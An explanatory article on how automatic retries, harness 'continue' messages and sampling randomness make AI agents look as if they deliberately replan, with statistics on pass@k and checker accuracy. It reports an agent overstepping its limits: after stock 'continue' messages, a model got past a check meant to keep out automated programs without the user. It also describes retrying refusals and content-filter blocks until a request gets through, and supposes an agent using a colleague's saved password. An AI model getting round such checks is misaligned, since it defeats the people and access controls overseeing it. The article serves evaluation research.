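# Automatic Retries and Random Resampling Mistaken for Deliberate Replanning by AI Agents

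## What counts as a retry, and who starts it?

An AI agent is a language model running inside a program, called the harness or scaffold, that lets it act. The model only takes in and produces text. The harness does everything else, including opening files, sending requests and deciding when to call the model again. When a step fails, an agent often tries again, sometimes by a different route. Sometimes the model is deliberately looking for a way around the problem. At other times a rule in the harness has run the model again, and the second answer differs from the first because most harnesses choose the model's words partly at random. Someone reading the record afterwards can easily mistake the second case for the first.

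### One agent, one loop

Suppose a company asks an agent to total last month's sales. The harness assembles the model's context, which is all the text the model gets for one call. Here it contains the task, a description of the available tools and any standing instructions. The model replies with a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a tool and its arguments, in this case a request to read `sales.csv`. The harness opens the file, adds the contents to the context and calls the model again. The model makes another tool call to sum the sales, gets the result, and then writes an answer with no tool call in it, so the harness stops. *Python SDK*, Anthropic's documentation for its client library, describes the same cycle, in which each pass makes one request to the model, and the library runs any tool named in the response and returns the result on the next pass.

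A run is the whole execution, from the start of the task to the final grading. An attempt is one try at the task or at a step of it, so a run can include many attempts. If the agent finds that `sales.csv` is missing and opens `sales_march.csv` instead, it has made two attempts at reading the data within one run. The model has no memory of its own between calls, so any information it uses about an earlier failure has to be in the context or in a file it opens.

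Harnesses differ a good deal, and the differences show up in results. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) paired five models with four configurable harnesses, counting retry, timeout and stopping rules as part of the harness. On 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 in a harness called OpenHands and 19 in a sparser one called PI, while GPT-6 Astra solved 31 in OpenHands and 38 in PI. They counted a single run per task and did not measure variation between runs, so the exact gaps deserve some caution.

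### Two ways for an attempt to begin

An attempt is model-initiated if the model was free to stop but produced another action instead. It is harness-triggered if a rule in the software called the model again. Which component made the call can't separate the two, because only the harness can call the model. Suppose the loop returns "file not found" and the model opens another file. The second attempt is model-initiated, because the model could have written "I could not find the data" and finished. If it had written that and a harness rule had rejected it, the next attempt would be harness-triggered.

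Li and colleagues applied a similar distinction to real records. They took ten pairs of Terminal-Bench runs, each pair using the same task and model under OpenHands and PI, and coded every failure signal the agent could have acted on. The model initiated 180 of the 192 responses. This is decent evidence that agents sometimes try again without software making them do so. But the count covers only visible failure signals in the final, scored runs, so it misses requests that a client library silently resent and runs that the researchers discarded and repeated.

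### The layers of repetition

Repetition can enter at seven places, from the network connection up to the person running the experiment.

| What repeats | Who starts it | What the model sees of the earlier attempt | Do files and other side effects survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A failed network request | Client library | Nothing | Yes, though the lost reply never acted on anything |
| A request whose reply was malformed or refused | Harness, if it asks again by rule; the model, if it corrects a returned error | Nothing, or an error message | Yes; a rejected tool call never ran |
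| A failed tool | The tool's own code, or the model with a new call | Only the last result, or the error as well | Yes, including whatever a half-finished call did |
| The model's turn, after it stops | Harness, with a "continue" message | The whole conversation | Yes |
| The task, from the start | Harness or an outer script | Nothing, a summary or a handoff note | Only if the restart reuses the same workspace |
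| Parallel samples, one selected | Harness | Nothing of the other samples | Those of the selected sample, if each has its own workspace |
| The whole run | Evaluator | Nothing | No, if each run gets a fresh environment |

#### Resent requests and rejected replies

AWS's *Retries* explains that network calls sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the request, such as a dropped connection or too much traffic on a server. Client libraries therefore resend failed requests. Anthropic sets two automatic retries by default, with a short and growing pause between them, for connection errors, timeouts, rate limits and server faults. LangChain's *Dealing with API Errors*, which covers an older version of that agent framework, lists a default of up to six retries. Counting conventions also vary, and *Retries and Resilience*, from the database company Pinecone, notes that three retries mean four attempts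 in total. Attempts multiply when more than one layer retries, so a framework with six retries on top of a client with two can send 7 × 3 = 21 requests for one step, unless a developer turns off retries in one layer.

The model receives no trace of this. After a timeout, it may already have answered. In *API Dashboard Shows More Requests Than Sent via Python SDK*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user found that the service had processed one request twice and generated two responses. The reply attributed this to the library's automatic resend, and said the first generation may well have finished without the user's program receiving it. This is one user's report, but it shows how a program can act on the model's second answer while its owner believes there was only one.

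Sometimes the reply arrives but the harness cannot use it. In *Claw-Eval*, an evaluation suite of 300 agent tasks, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the format check on tool calls rejected 3.3% of calls across 14 models. A harness can discard such a reply and request another with the same context, return the error and let the model correct itself, or end the run. OpenHands ends a run after repeated identical failing actions, and Li and colleagues traced 55 ended runs to that rule. In 48 of them, the model Kimi K3 had kept sending an edit command without the text to insert. The same model avoided this error in a harness with separate tools for writing and editing.

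Some software also retries refusals automatically, and here the risk of misreading is greater. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, publishes an evaluation framework called Inspect. UK AISI's *ReAct Agent* describes a setting in Inspect's standard agent that repeats a request when a content filter has stopped the output, because a request near the filter's boundary may get through on another try. The setting is off by default. A more elaborate agent, deepagent, retries refusals three times by default, according to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.agent*. If a record shows a refusal followed by compliance, the only reason could therefore be that the software sampled the model again.

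#### Tools that run twice

Tools can also retry requests through their own client libraries. Pinecone's library resends failed requests of every type by default, including those that write or delete data. If an agent's search tool uses that library and a resend succeeds, the agent gets one slow success, and the model and harness may have no record of the failure. Side effects matter more at this layer than below it because tools act on the world. Resending a search does little harm, but resending "email this invoice" may send two invoices if the first message went out and only the confirmation was lost.

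A model can retry a failed tool call only if the harness returns the failure to it. Li and colleagues describe Kimi K3 on an image-editing task under two harnesses. In both runs, the model wrote a command that left the image editor waiting indefinitely for input. PI's command shell has no default time limit, so the call hung until the 40-minute deadline and the run failed. The other harness, openJiuwen, cut the call off after 300 seconds and returned a timeout. The model then worked out that its script never told the editor to quit. By luck, the hung command had already written the output image, which the model found and checked, and the run passed. The first record would suggest that the model gives up and the second that it is resourceful, even though the same model made the same mistake in both runs.

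#### Messages that tell the model to continue

A model that stops calling tools may have finished, may have forgotten to submit its answer, or may have concluded that it should go no further. Many harnesses treat all three cases alike. Inspect's standard agent runs until the model calls a `submit()` tool. If a reply contains no tool call, the harness adds a message that begins "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement" and asks the model to submit if it believes it is done. UK AISI describes the missing call as typically an oversight, which is a reasonable description of a model that announces a submission and then fails to make it. The framework's guide to building custom agents lists a broader option, urging the model to continue after it *decides* to stop, in UK AISI's phrasing. If a developer turns off the `submit()` tool, the run by default ends as soon as the model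 stops calling tools.

Li and colleagues report a case in which automatic messages from a harness changed the outcome. GPT-6 Astra was working on an office task when it ran into a check meant to keep automated programs out. Under all three harnesses tested, it stopped and asked the user to complete the check. Two of the runs ended there and scored zero. In the third, the openJiuwen harness twice sent its stock message, "Continue working on the original task", and the model then got past the check without the user and finished the task. Viewed alone, the third run makes the agent look persistent, but the model had first asked the user for help, as it did in the other two runs. Such cases seem uncommon. openJiuwen sent the message on 9 of the model's 120 tasks in that set, and this was the only one where it changed the outcome relative to both other harnesses.

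A harness can also reopen a task after the model has submitted an answer. Inspect allows one submission by default, but its documentation includes a sample agent for security puzzles that allows three. With that setting, Inspect grades each answer and, if it is wrong, lets the model continue in the same conversation. The model then has the grader's verdict, which it could not have obtained through its own effort.

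#### Restarts, parallel samples and repeated runs

Long tasks outgrow the agent's context. In an account of its own long-running coding harness, Anthropic contrasts two ways of handling this. In compaction, the harness summarises the earlier conversation and the same agent continues. In a context reset, the harness clears everything and starts a fresh agent with a structured handoff note. Anthropic also mentions a method popular among developers, called "Ralph Wiggum", in which scripts keep an agent working in continuous cycles. Because the scripts keep it going, the agent can work all night without choosing to continue.

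Inspect can also rerun a task after a software error crashes it, though UK AISI's *inspect eval-retry* lists no retries as the default. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* warns that if certain kinds of input trigger the crash, those inputs get "re-rolled" more often than the rest, which can raise their chance of success. Inspect keeps the original errors in a separate field so that an evaluator can compare retried tasks with the others.

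Selection among parallel samples, often called best-of-n, also hides repetition. The harness sends the model the same prompt n times, a second model or a scoring rule picks one answer, and only that answer enters the conversation. If the selection happens before any tool runs, the rejected samples leave no side effects. A reader who sees only the selected answer may think the model got it right on the first try.

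The highest-level retries come from the evaluator, who repeats whole runs, usually to measure reliability. Ye and colleagues ran each task three times, using a fresh sandbox (an isolated environment) for each run and resetting the logs of the simulated services between runs. They also built their own harness with no model-specific retry rules, because commercial harnesses differ in their retry policies and change between releases. Evaluators also repeat runs to replace failed ones. Li and colleagues reran tasks after infrastructure failures and counted only the last run. A guide from LangChain shows developers how to leave errored runs out of the log, rerun only the unsuccessful examples and add the results to the same experiment. This is sensible if a network fault caused the errors, but if the agent's own behaviour caused them, it leaves some of the agent's failures out of the log.

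### How files make separate calls look like one effort

Suppose the harness stops the sales agent after an hour and starts a new one in the same folder. The first agent left a half-repaired script and a text file with the line "database rejects requests over 100 rows". The new agent's context holds only the original task. It lists the folder, reads the note, finishes the script and fetches the data a hundred rows at a time. The harness started this second attempt, and the work came from two separate series of model calls, though the folder's history looks like the work of one persistent engineer.

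Some harnesses pass information between model calls through files instead of a conversation. In Anthropic's coding system, for example, a planner, a builder and a tester each read files that another has written. Knowledge accumulates in such a system, so later attempts are informed by earlier work. But the files cannot show that any single model call kept pursuing the goal after it failed.

Leftover files can also accidentally improve later results. If an evaluator intends five independent runs but forgets to clear the folder between them, the agent may find the first run's output during the second run and improve it. Steady improvement from run to run would then be due to the leftover files.

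### Replanning, blind resampling and stereotyped retry

The means are the method an agent uses to pursue a goal, such as a particular tool or file path. Replanning is changing the means because of what a failure revealed, while keeping the goal. Information about the failure therefore has to reach the model and affect what it does next. For example, an agent that switches to a smaller request after an "over 100 rows" error has replanned if a different error, such as a wrong password, would have led it to do something else.

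In blind resampling, the harness sends the original input again with no trace of the failed attempt, so any change of method can't be a response to the failure. In stereotyped retry, the agent repeats the failed action, or a superficial variant of it, regardless of why it failed. For example, if a folder is read-only, an agent that tries to save a report there under three different names is making stereotyped retries, while one that saves it in another folder is replanning.

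Repeating a call is sometimes sensible. In one experiment, Ye and colleagues made calls to simulated services fail at random, each with a probability of up to 0.6. Even at 0.6, four identical calls give at least one clean response about 87% of the time (1 − 0.6⁴), so resending the same call is a good policy. Their robustness score gives credit for a tool once the agent later gets a successful response from it. The score therefore measures recovery, and an agent could earn full marks without ever changing its approach.

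Li and colleagues coded 192 responses to failures and found only 11 cases of outright repetition, 7 of them in a single run. Changes of strategy, the responses that look most like determination, were nearly as rare. There were 16, about 8% of the total, and all of them resolved the problem. Most of the remaining responses, 133, were diagnosis or a targeted repair of the current approach, which fixed the problem in 116 cases.

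Who started an attempt and whether it involved replanning are separate questions. Anthropic's web design harness ran a generating agent for 5 to 15 rounds per design, and an evaluating agent critiqued each round. The generator had instructions to refine its direction if scores were going well and to switch to a different aesthetic if they were not. In one run, on a website for a Dutch art museum, it scrapped its work in the tenth round and rebuilt the site as a three-dimensional gallery. The harness started that attempt and the prompt allowed a change of direction, but the model chose when to make the change and what to build, with nine rounds of feedback available. Conversely, a model that sends the same broken command five times when it is free to stop has started each attempt itself without replanning.

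### One log, four causes

Here is a short log from the sales agent, of the kind that records tool calls and results only.

```
09:14:02  get_sales(source="live database")    error: connection refused
09:14:31  get_sales(source="nightly backup")   ok, 4,212 rows
09:15:10  submit(total)                        graded correct
```

The obvious reading, that the agent found a way around the failure, may be right. This would be model-initiated replanning: the harness put the error into the context, and the model turned to the backup because the live database was down, although it could have reported the failure and stopped. If the error had been a misspelt column name, the model would have corrected the spelling and kept using the database.

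The same three lines would appear in the log if the harness discarded any step that ended in a connection error and called the model again with the original input. If the model opens the backup first in three calls out of ten, whatever the state of the database, the second call could have done so by chance. The model would never have received the error, and the second call would be a blind resample.

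Another possibility is that the model read the error, wrote that the database was unreachable and asked what to do. Because that message contained no tool call, the harness replied with its stock instruction to continue, and the model went to the backup. The model replanned, since it used what the failure had revealed, but the decision to carry on came from the harness. Neither message is in the log because neither is a tool call.

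The last possibility is that the model requested both sources at the outset, intending to compare them, and the harness ran the calls one after the other. Many models can request several tools in one reply. The model had already requested the backup when the database refused the connection, so the request was not a reaction to the failure. The harness would have run it even if the database had answered.

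An investigator could tell these four apart using the exact input to each model call, the harness's own messages, and a record of which tool calls came from the same reply.

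## Why does a model try something different when asked the same thing again?

Under blind resampling, the second answer often differs from the first even though the input is the same. Language models produce text through a series of random draws, and a different draw near the start can lead an agent to a different tool, file or plan.

### Choosing one token at a time

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce the next one, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software then converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random, which engineers call sampling. The conversion uses the softmax formula:

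pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i and pᵢ is its probability. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. A lower temperature widens the gaps between likely and unlikely tokens, and a higher one narrows them.

Suppose the sales agent has written "I'll take the figures from the" and the only plausible next tokens are "database", "backup" and "invoices", with scores of 1.79, 1.10 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of these scores are about 6, 3 and 1, so the probabilities are about 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Halving the temperature squares the exponentials to about 36, 9 and 1, which raises the probability of "database" to about 0.78.

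| Temperature | "database" | "backup" | "invoices" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

The formula would divide by zero at a temperature of 0, so software uses greedy decoding at that setting, which means it always picks the highest-scoring token.

Developers cannot always choose the temperature, and the value in a harness's settings may not be the one in use. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user who asked for 0.1 got an error saying that the model supports only the default of 1. Another thread there, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, notes that reasoning models generally allow no sampling settings, although GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature when its reasoning effort is "none". An error alerts the developer, but an unsupported setting may instead have no effect. The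 *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, which relays requests to many companies' models, warns that this happens with temperature in Claude Opus 4.7. Griptape's *anthropic_utils*, part of a library for building agents, also treats temperature as unsupported in later Opus models and in Sonnet from version 5.0. A log could therefore show a temperature of 0 for a model that was sampling at random.

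In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026), Gemini 3 Pro repeated the same actions in over 99% of runs, even at a temperature of 0.7, when run through a cloud service. Its actions began to vary only when Mehta also set top_p, which limits sampling to the most probable tokens, to 0.95. This is surprising because top_p should only narrow the choice of tokens.

### How one token changes a whole run

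Each sampled token becomes part of the input for every later token. If the model samples "backup", it requests the backup, the harness adds 4,212 rows to the context, and everything the model writes next depends on those rows. If it samples "database", the context will contain a connection error instead.

Many differences between runs affect only details. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks, such as looking up a contact or booking a meeting, at a temperature of 1. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any difference between runs came from the model. The choice and order of tools scored an average of 0.87 for consistency, where 1 means that every run called the same tools in the same order. The arguments passed to the tools were less consistent, at 0.69. Vague requests, such as "Help me prepare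 for my meetings tomorrow", lowered these scores to 0.79 and 0.52. The final answers matched word for word less than 5% of the time. But these runs averaged only about two or three tool calls, so the models had little opportunity to change their method.

Mehta ran each of four models ten times on each of 200 questions that require facts from several documents, at a temperature of 0.7. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 2.3 distinct action sequences per ten runs of the same question, and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 4.2. Questions that took more steps tended to produce more distinct sequences, with a correlation of 0.51 across the four models.

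How much a model's attempts vary also depends on its capability. Researchers at Princeton found that smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones, or more so, and they attribute this to larger models having more ways of solving a task. If they are right, a strong model may look more inventive than a weak one under blind resampling, even if both respond to failure in the same way.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, examined where repeated runs of the same task first differ. They ran each task in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automated tests, ten times under each of 12 combinations of model, harness and temperature. For DeepSWE-preview at its recommended temperature, in the simpler of the two harnesses, the median first difference was at the fifth token.

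One of their cases shows how a small difference between runs can change the outcome. The model Qwen3-32B had to add a feature to Django, a web framework. Two runs, both at a temperature of 0, were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file and put its new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, studied the code more carefully and passed the tests. If a harness had made these attempts one after the other, the second would look as if the model had learned from the first, even though neither run had any information about the other.

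### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, but the same input often gives different text because the model's token scores can shift slightly between runs.

Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, but subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

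A model's scores for the same request can vary slightly, mainly because servers process requests from many users together in batches. The number of requests in a batch affects the order of additions, which can change the scores. Users can't see or control this traffic. A common explanation is instead that the many cores of a graphics chip finish their work in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines argues that this is wrong for language models, since the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one chip, gives the same result every time.

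A small numerical difference usually doesn't change which token the model chooses. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that it can when the top probabilities are close. Thinking Machines asked a Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". When the engineers fixed the order of additions, all 1,000 answers matched. The fix also made the model slower. In a separate timing test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42.

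Hardware can have the same effect. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, note that different types of graphics chip add numbers in different orders. They built a method that makes a model's linear layers, which do most of its arithmetic, give identical results on three types of chip. They also found a cause unrelated to hardware. The prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the date, so the inputs changed when tests ran past midnight. This changed the number of prompts whose outputs diverged between chips by up to 37.6%. Before assuming that a retry used the original input, it helps to check for inserted details such as the date.

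For agents, the variation can be large enough to change scores. In ten repetitions by Bjarnason and colleagues at a temperature of 0, Qwen3-32B in the R2E-Gym harness solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks. Across all 12 combinations, the gap between the best and worst repetition ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to 0 did not reliably narrow it. Some of this variation may come from outside the model's server. Tools can vary in their timing or results, and *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) also lists outside services and scoring design as sources of randomness.

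Mehta found less variation in a smaller test of 20 questions with five runs each. At a temperature of 0, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed a single action sequence per question, while Llama averaged 2.3 different sequences. So temperature 0 can make some agents repeat themselves almost perfectly, at least on short tasks. But a changed answer at that setting is still weak evidence that the model reconsidered anything.

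An evaluator who lowers the temperature to get cleaner logs may end up studying a noticeably worse agent. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at 0 in the simpler harness, though another model, Devstral-2, did about equally well at both temperatures it was tested at.

### Three methods and no memory

The sales agent can show how much variety chance produces without learning. On every attempt, it picks the live database (A) with probability 0.6, the nightly backup (B) with probability 0.3, or adding up individual invoices (C) with probability 0.1. In practice many tokens go into such a choice, but only the overall probabilities matter here. After each failure the harness clears the context and the workspace, so no attempt can influence the next.

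If a model chooses independently on each attempt among three methods with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, two successive attempts use the same method with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. A reader who sees a failed attempt followed by another will therefore see a change of method 54% of the time.

Over five attempts, a method chosen with probability p each time appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁵. This is 0.990 for A, 0.832 for B and 0.410 for C. These add up to 2.23, the average number of distinct methods in the log. All five attempts use the same method only 8% of the time, and all three methods appear 31% of the time, even though the agent learns nothing between attempts.

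This agent looks more resourceful at a higher temperature. With the probabilities in the table above, successive attempts at a temperature of 0.5 differ 35% of the time, and five attempts use 1.77 distinct methods on average. At a temperature of 2, the figures are 63% and 2.49.

Real agents show a similar amount of variety. In ten attempts, the imaginary agent would use 2.62 distinct means on average, within Mehta's range of 2.3 to 4.2 distinct action sequences. The comparison is loose because different action sequences can use the same means. But Mehta's runs were independent, and the tools kept no record of earlier runs, so none of the variety came from agents learning from a previous failure.

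### What stopping at the first success does to the log

Now suppose the database is down for good, the backup is corrupt and only the invoices give the right total. The harness keeps starting new attempts until one succeeds. C has a one in ten chance each time, so the first success takes ten attempts on average: nine failures, about six by A and three by B, and then C. A log might read:

```
A  A  B  A  A  A  B  A  B  C
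```

The agent seems to escalate its search, trying the obvious source first, then the second, and then the laborious one when both have failed. In 71% of such logs, both A and B appear before C. In 45%, the three first appear in the order A, B, C, from the most common method to the least.

C always comes last because the harness stops once the model tries it. If the harness made ten attempts regardless of the results, C would be as likely to come first as last. The chance of C on the tenth attempt, after nine failures, is still 10%. An agent that learned from its failures would pick C more often as they accumulated, which makes it possible to test for learning.

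The number of attempts varies widely around the average. One in ten runs succeeds on the first attempt, about half succeed within seven, and 12% need more than twenty. A reader who saw only one of the longest logs would probably think the agent was unusually determined, though it behaved the same way in every run.

A limit on attempts makes the evidence more misleading. If the harness stops after five attempts, 59 runs in 100 never reach C. Of the 41 that do, 10 succeed on the first attempt and 31 succeed after at least one failure. Someone who collects only successful runs will have 31 examples of an agent that kept trying until it succeeded, and will miss the 59 runs in which the same agent failed every time.

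The example is more worrying if C is forbidden, such as using a colleague's saved password. The memoryless agent would use the password on the first attempt in 10% of runs, before anything had gone wrong. When it does so after the permitted routes have failed, someone reading the log could think it broke the rules because of those failures. The harm is just as real either way, but a fix aimed at how the agent handles failure would not address the cause.

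### Why resending a request to an ordinary service is different

A deterministic service gives the same output whenever it receives the same input in the same state. If a database rejects a request because of a misspelt column name, it will reject that request every time it is sent. Resending helps only when the fault is temporary, so when a resend succeeds, an engineer can reasonably infer that something outside the request has changed.

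When a model's new attempt succeeds, that doesn't show that the obstacle has cleared. The attempt can succeed even if the obstacle is permanent and the input is identical, because the model's reply can differ. For example, the sales database will stay down however many times the request is resent, but if the agent makes 22 separate attempts, there is a 90% chance that at least one uses the invoices and succeeds. Evaluators call this kind of figure pass@k.

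Refusals work the same way. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of refusing a certain request on each independent attempt, and the harness retries refusals up to three times, as Inspect's deepagent does by default. The model then has a 34% chance of complying within four attempts (1 − 0.9⁴), even though nobody has persuaded it or changed the request.

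## What do success rates over several attempts measure?

The sales agent has a success rate of 10% on one attempt and 90% over 22 attempts with the same model. To interpret a success rate, readers need to know how many attempts it allows and how it combines their results. Four measures cover most cases.

| Measure | Definition | When it is useful |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | Chance that a single attempt succeeds | The user takes the first answer |
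| pass@k | Chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds | Someone can check every answer and keep one that works |
| pass^k | Chance that all of k independent attempts succeed | The agent has to get the same job right every time |
| recovery@k | Share of initially failed tasks solved within k further attempts made in sequence | The question is what happens after a failure |

Attempts are independent if none of them affects another. Attempts that share a context may not be independent. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that two small code models did worse when they could see their own failed program.

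### Estimating the rates from ten attempts

Suppose an evaluator gives the sales agent one task ten times, clearing the workspace each time, and it succeeds twice. The estimate of pass@1 is 2/10, or 0.20. For larger k, the standard formula comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's early code-writing model Codex. With n attempts and c successes, it is:

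pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, and the fraction is the share of those groups that contain only failures. If two of ten attempts succeed, 28 of the 45 possible pairs contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 28/45, or about 0.38.

The measure pass^k comes from Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a test in which agents handle customer-service requests from simulated users. They argued that pass@k suits the discovery of solutions, while customer service needs an agent that succeeds consistently. Their estimate is:

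pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Only one of the 45 pairs contains both successes, so pass^2 is 1/45, or 0.02.

Putting the observed rate of 0.2 straight into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pᵏ gives 0.36 for pass@2, which is slightly low, and 0.04 for pass^2, which is almost double the correct estimate. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain that using pᵏ to estimate pass^k amounts to drawing attempts with replacement, so the same success can be counted twice.

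The formulas with C are unbiased, meaning they are right on average over many evaluations, but any one estimate can be far off. In a worked example from *AgentWorld* (2026), a framework for testing agents in simulated conversations, an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 trials. Its pass@8 is 100% and its pass^8 is 2.2%, which *AgentWorld* takes as the chance that eight users in a row are well served. The 2.2% is unreliable, because one more success would have raised it to 20%, and two more to 100%. If the agent really succeeds 80% of the time, the chance of eight successes in a row is 17%. An evaluator who wants a reliable estimate of pass^8 needs many more than ten attempts per task.

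An agent that fails all ten attempts may still be able to solve the task. The estimate of pass@k is 0 for every k up to ten, but an agent with a 10% chance of success on each attempt fails ten times in a row 35% of the time.

### How a harness turns several attempts into one score

Suppose the harness allows the agent up to five attempts per run and stops when a checker approves one. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success and the checker is always right, 67% of runs succeed (1 − 0.8⁵). Each run produces a single final answer, so an evaluator could report a single-run success rate of 67%. That figure is correct for the model and harness together, but for the model alone it is pass@5. The model's pass@1 is still 20%.

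Users can expect 67% only if they have the checker. A programmer with a thorough set of tests can rerun the agent until they pass, but nobody has a benchmark's hidden grader at work. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score of an oracle that already knows the tests and picks the best of k answers. In their experiments, a fine-tuned version of Codex solved 37.7% of problems with one answer each, and 77.5% when the tests picked from 100 answers per problem. Most of that gain depended on the tests, since choosing the answer with the highest average log-probability, which requires no tests, solved only 44.5%.

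Pass@k also rewards variety. For one of the smaller Codex models, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. More randomness helps when only one answer in a hundred has to be right. A developer who tunes an agent for pass@k may therefore lower its success rate on a single attempt.

A retry rule alone can produce a large improvement. *AEROS* (2026) tested a software system for robots with an alignment step made to fail half the time. The robot completed 49% of 100 trials without retries and 79% with one automatic retry. Two independent tries, each with a 50% chance of success, would give 75%. *AEROS* attributes the extra few points to replanning, but they are well within the margin of error, so chance explains them just as well.

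Even random guessing looks competent with enough retries. *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026) tested simple guessing rules on multi-step tasks where a wrong guess returned an error and changed nothing. Independent random guesses completed 1.27% of tasks when the test allowed eight errors and 78.56% when it allowed 56. With the same limits, a rule that also remembered which guesses had failed at the current step, still without planning, completed 6.54% and 100%.

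### Twenty steps and an imperfect checker

Retries matter most in long tasks, because every step has to work. If each of 20 steps succeeds 85% of the time, the whole task succeeds only 3.9% of the time (0.85²⁰). With up to five tries per step and a perfect checker, each step succeeds 99.99% of the time and the whole task 99.8%, even though each try still has an 85% chance of success.

Real checkers make mistakes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents*, a report on a harness for robots, worked out what those mistakes cost. Let p be the chance that one try succeeds, k the number of tries allowed and α the chance that the checker's verdict is right. Then:

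r = p(1 − α) + (1 − p)α

p* = pα(1 − rᵏ) / (1 − r)

Here r is the chance that the checker rejects an attempt, rightly or wrongly, and p* is the chance that the step ends in a real success that the checker approves.

If p = 0.85 and the checker is right 90% of the time, then out of 1,000 tries it approves 765 correct results and rejects 135 wrong ones. It also rejects 85 correct results, which usually just leads to another try. The 15 wrong results it approves do the damage, because the harness then moves on with a broken step. Each step actually succeeds 98.0% of the time, so the chance that 20 steps all succeed is 67%. Unlimited tries would raise that only to 68%, since the harness doesn't retry a step after a false approval.

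The table applies the formula to 20 steps at 85%, with up to five tries each. The middle column gives the share of runs in which the checker approves every step.

| Checker accuracy | Checker approves every step | Every step is really correct |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| 95% | 99.6% | 83% |
| 90% | 99% | 67% |
| 80% | 96% | 40% |
| 50% | 53% | 2% |

If the evaluator uses the checker's approvals as the score, a harness with a 90% accurate checker will report 99% success when the true rate is 67%. A separate grader would reveal the difference. At 50% accuracy, the checker is no better than chance, and the agent does worse than with no retries.

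Wang and colleagues also measured a real checker, a vision-language model that judged from camera images whether a robot had finished an action. On 90 test cases, it was right 93.3% of the time on average. All its errors were false approvals, the harmful kind. It approved 6.7% of failed actions and 13.3% of unfinished ones. For a five-step task in which each step succeeds 80% of the time, they calculate that a checker about this accurate raises the success rate from 33% to 91%.

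These figures assume that every try at a step has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier results. Wang and colleagues consider this assumption conservative, because a well-designed harness diagnoses the failure and improves the next try. They acknowledge, though, that repeating an action unchanged may produce the same failure.

### When tasks differ in difficulty

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails at random or always fails the same tasks. The two agents below have the same pass@1.

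| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Solves every task half the time | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

Putting the average of 0.5 into 1 − (1 − p)⁵ gives 0.97 for both. This is right only if every task is equally hard for the agent. When difficulty varies, using the average overstates pass@k, because extra attempts add little on tasks the agent nearly always or almost never solves. It also understates pass^k, because the agent keeps succeeding on the easy tasks. Milletarì and Kundu therefore estimate each rate task by task, then average the results.

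The error can be large. Chen and colleagues show three problems on which a single answer from Codex is correct with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Over 100 attempts, Codex is almost certain to solve each of the first two at least once, but has only a 39% chance of solving the third. Over the whole benchmark, it solved 28.8% of problems with one answer per problem and 70.2% with 100, whereas the formula based on the average gives almost 100%. On τ-bench, using the average gives too low a figure for repeated success. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt. If all the tasks had been equally hard, it would have solved about 2% of them eight times in a row (0.61⁸), but Yao and colleagues measured about 25%.

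Unequal difficulty also affects margins of error. Running the same tasks again shows how the agent does on those tasks but adds little information about tasks outside the test. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks of varying difficulty with 20 attempts each. The standard error was 2.5 percentage points when they treated the 400 results as separate tasks, and 7.3 points when they accounted for there being only 20 tasks. An evaluator who uses the smaller figure could report noise as an improvement.

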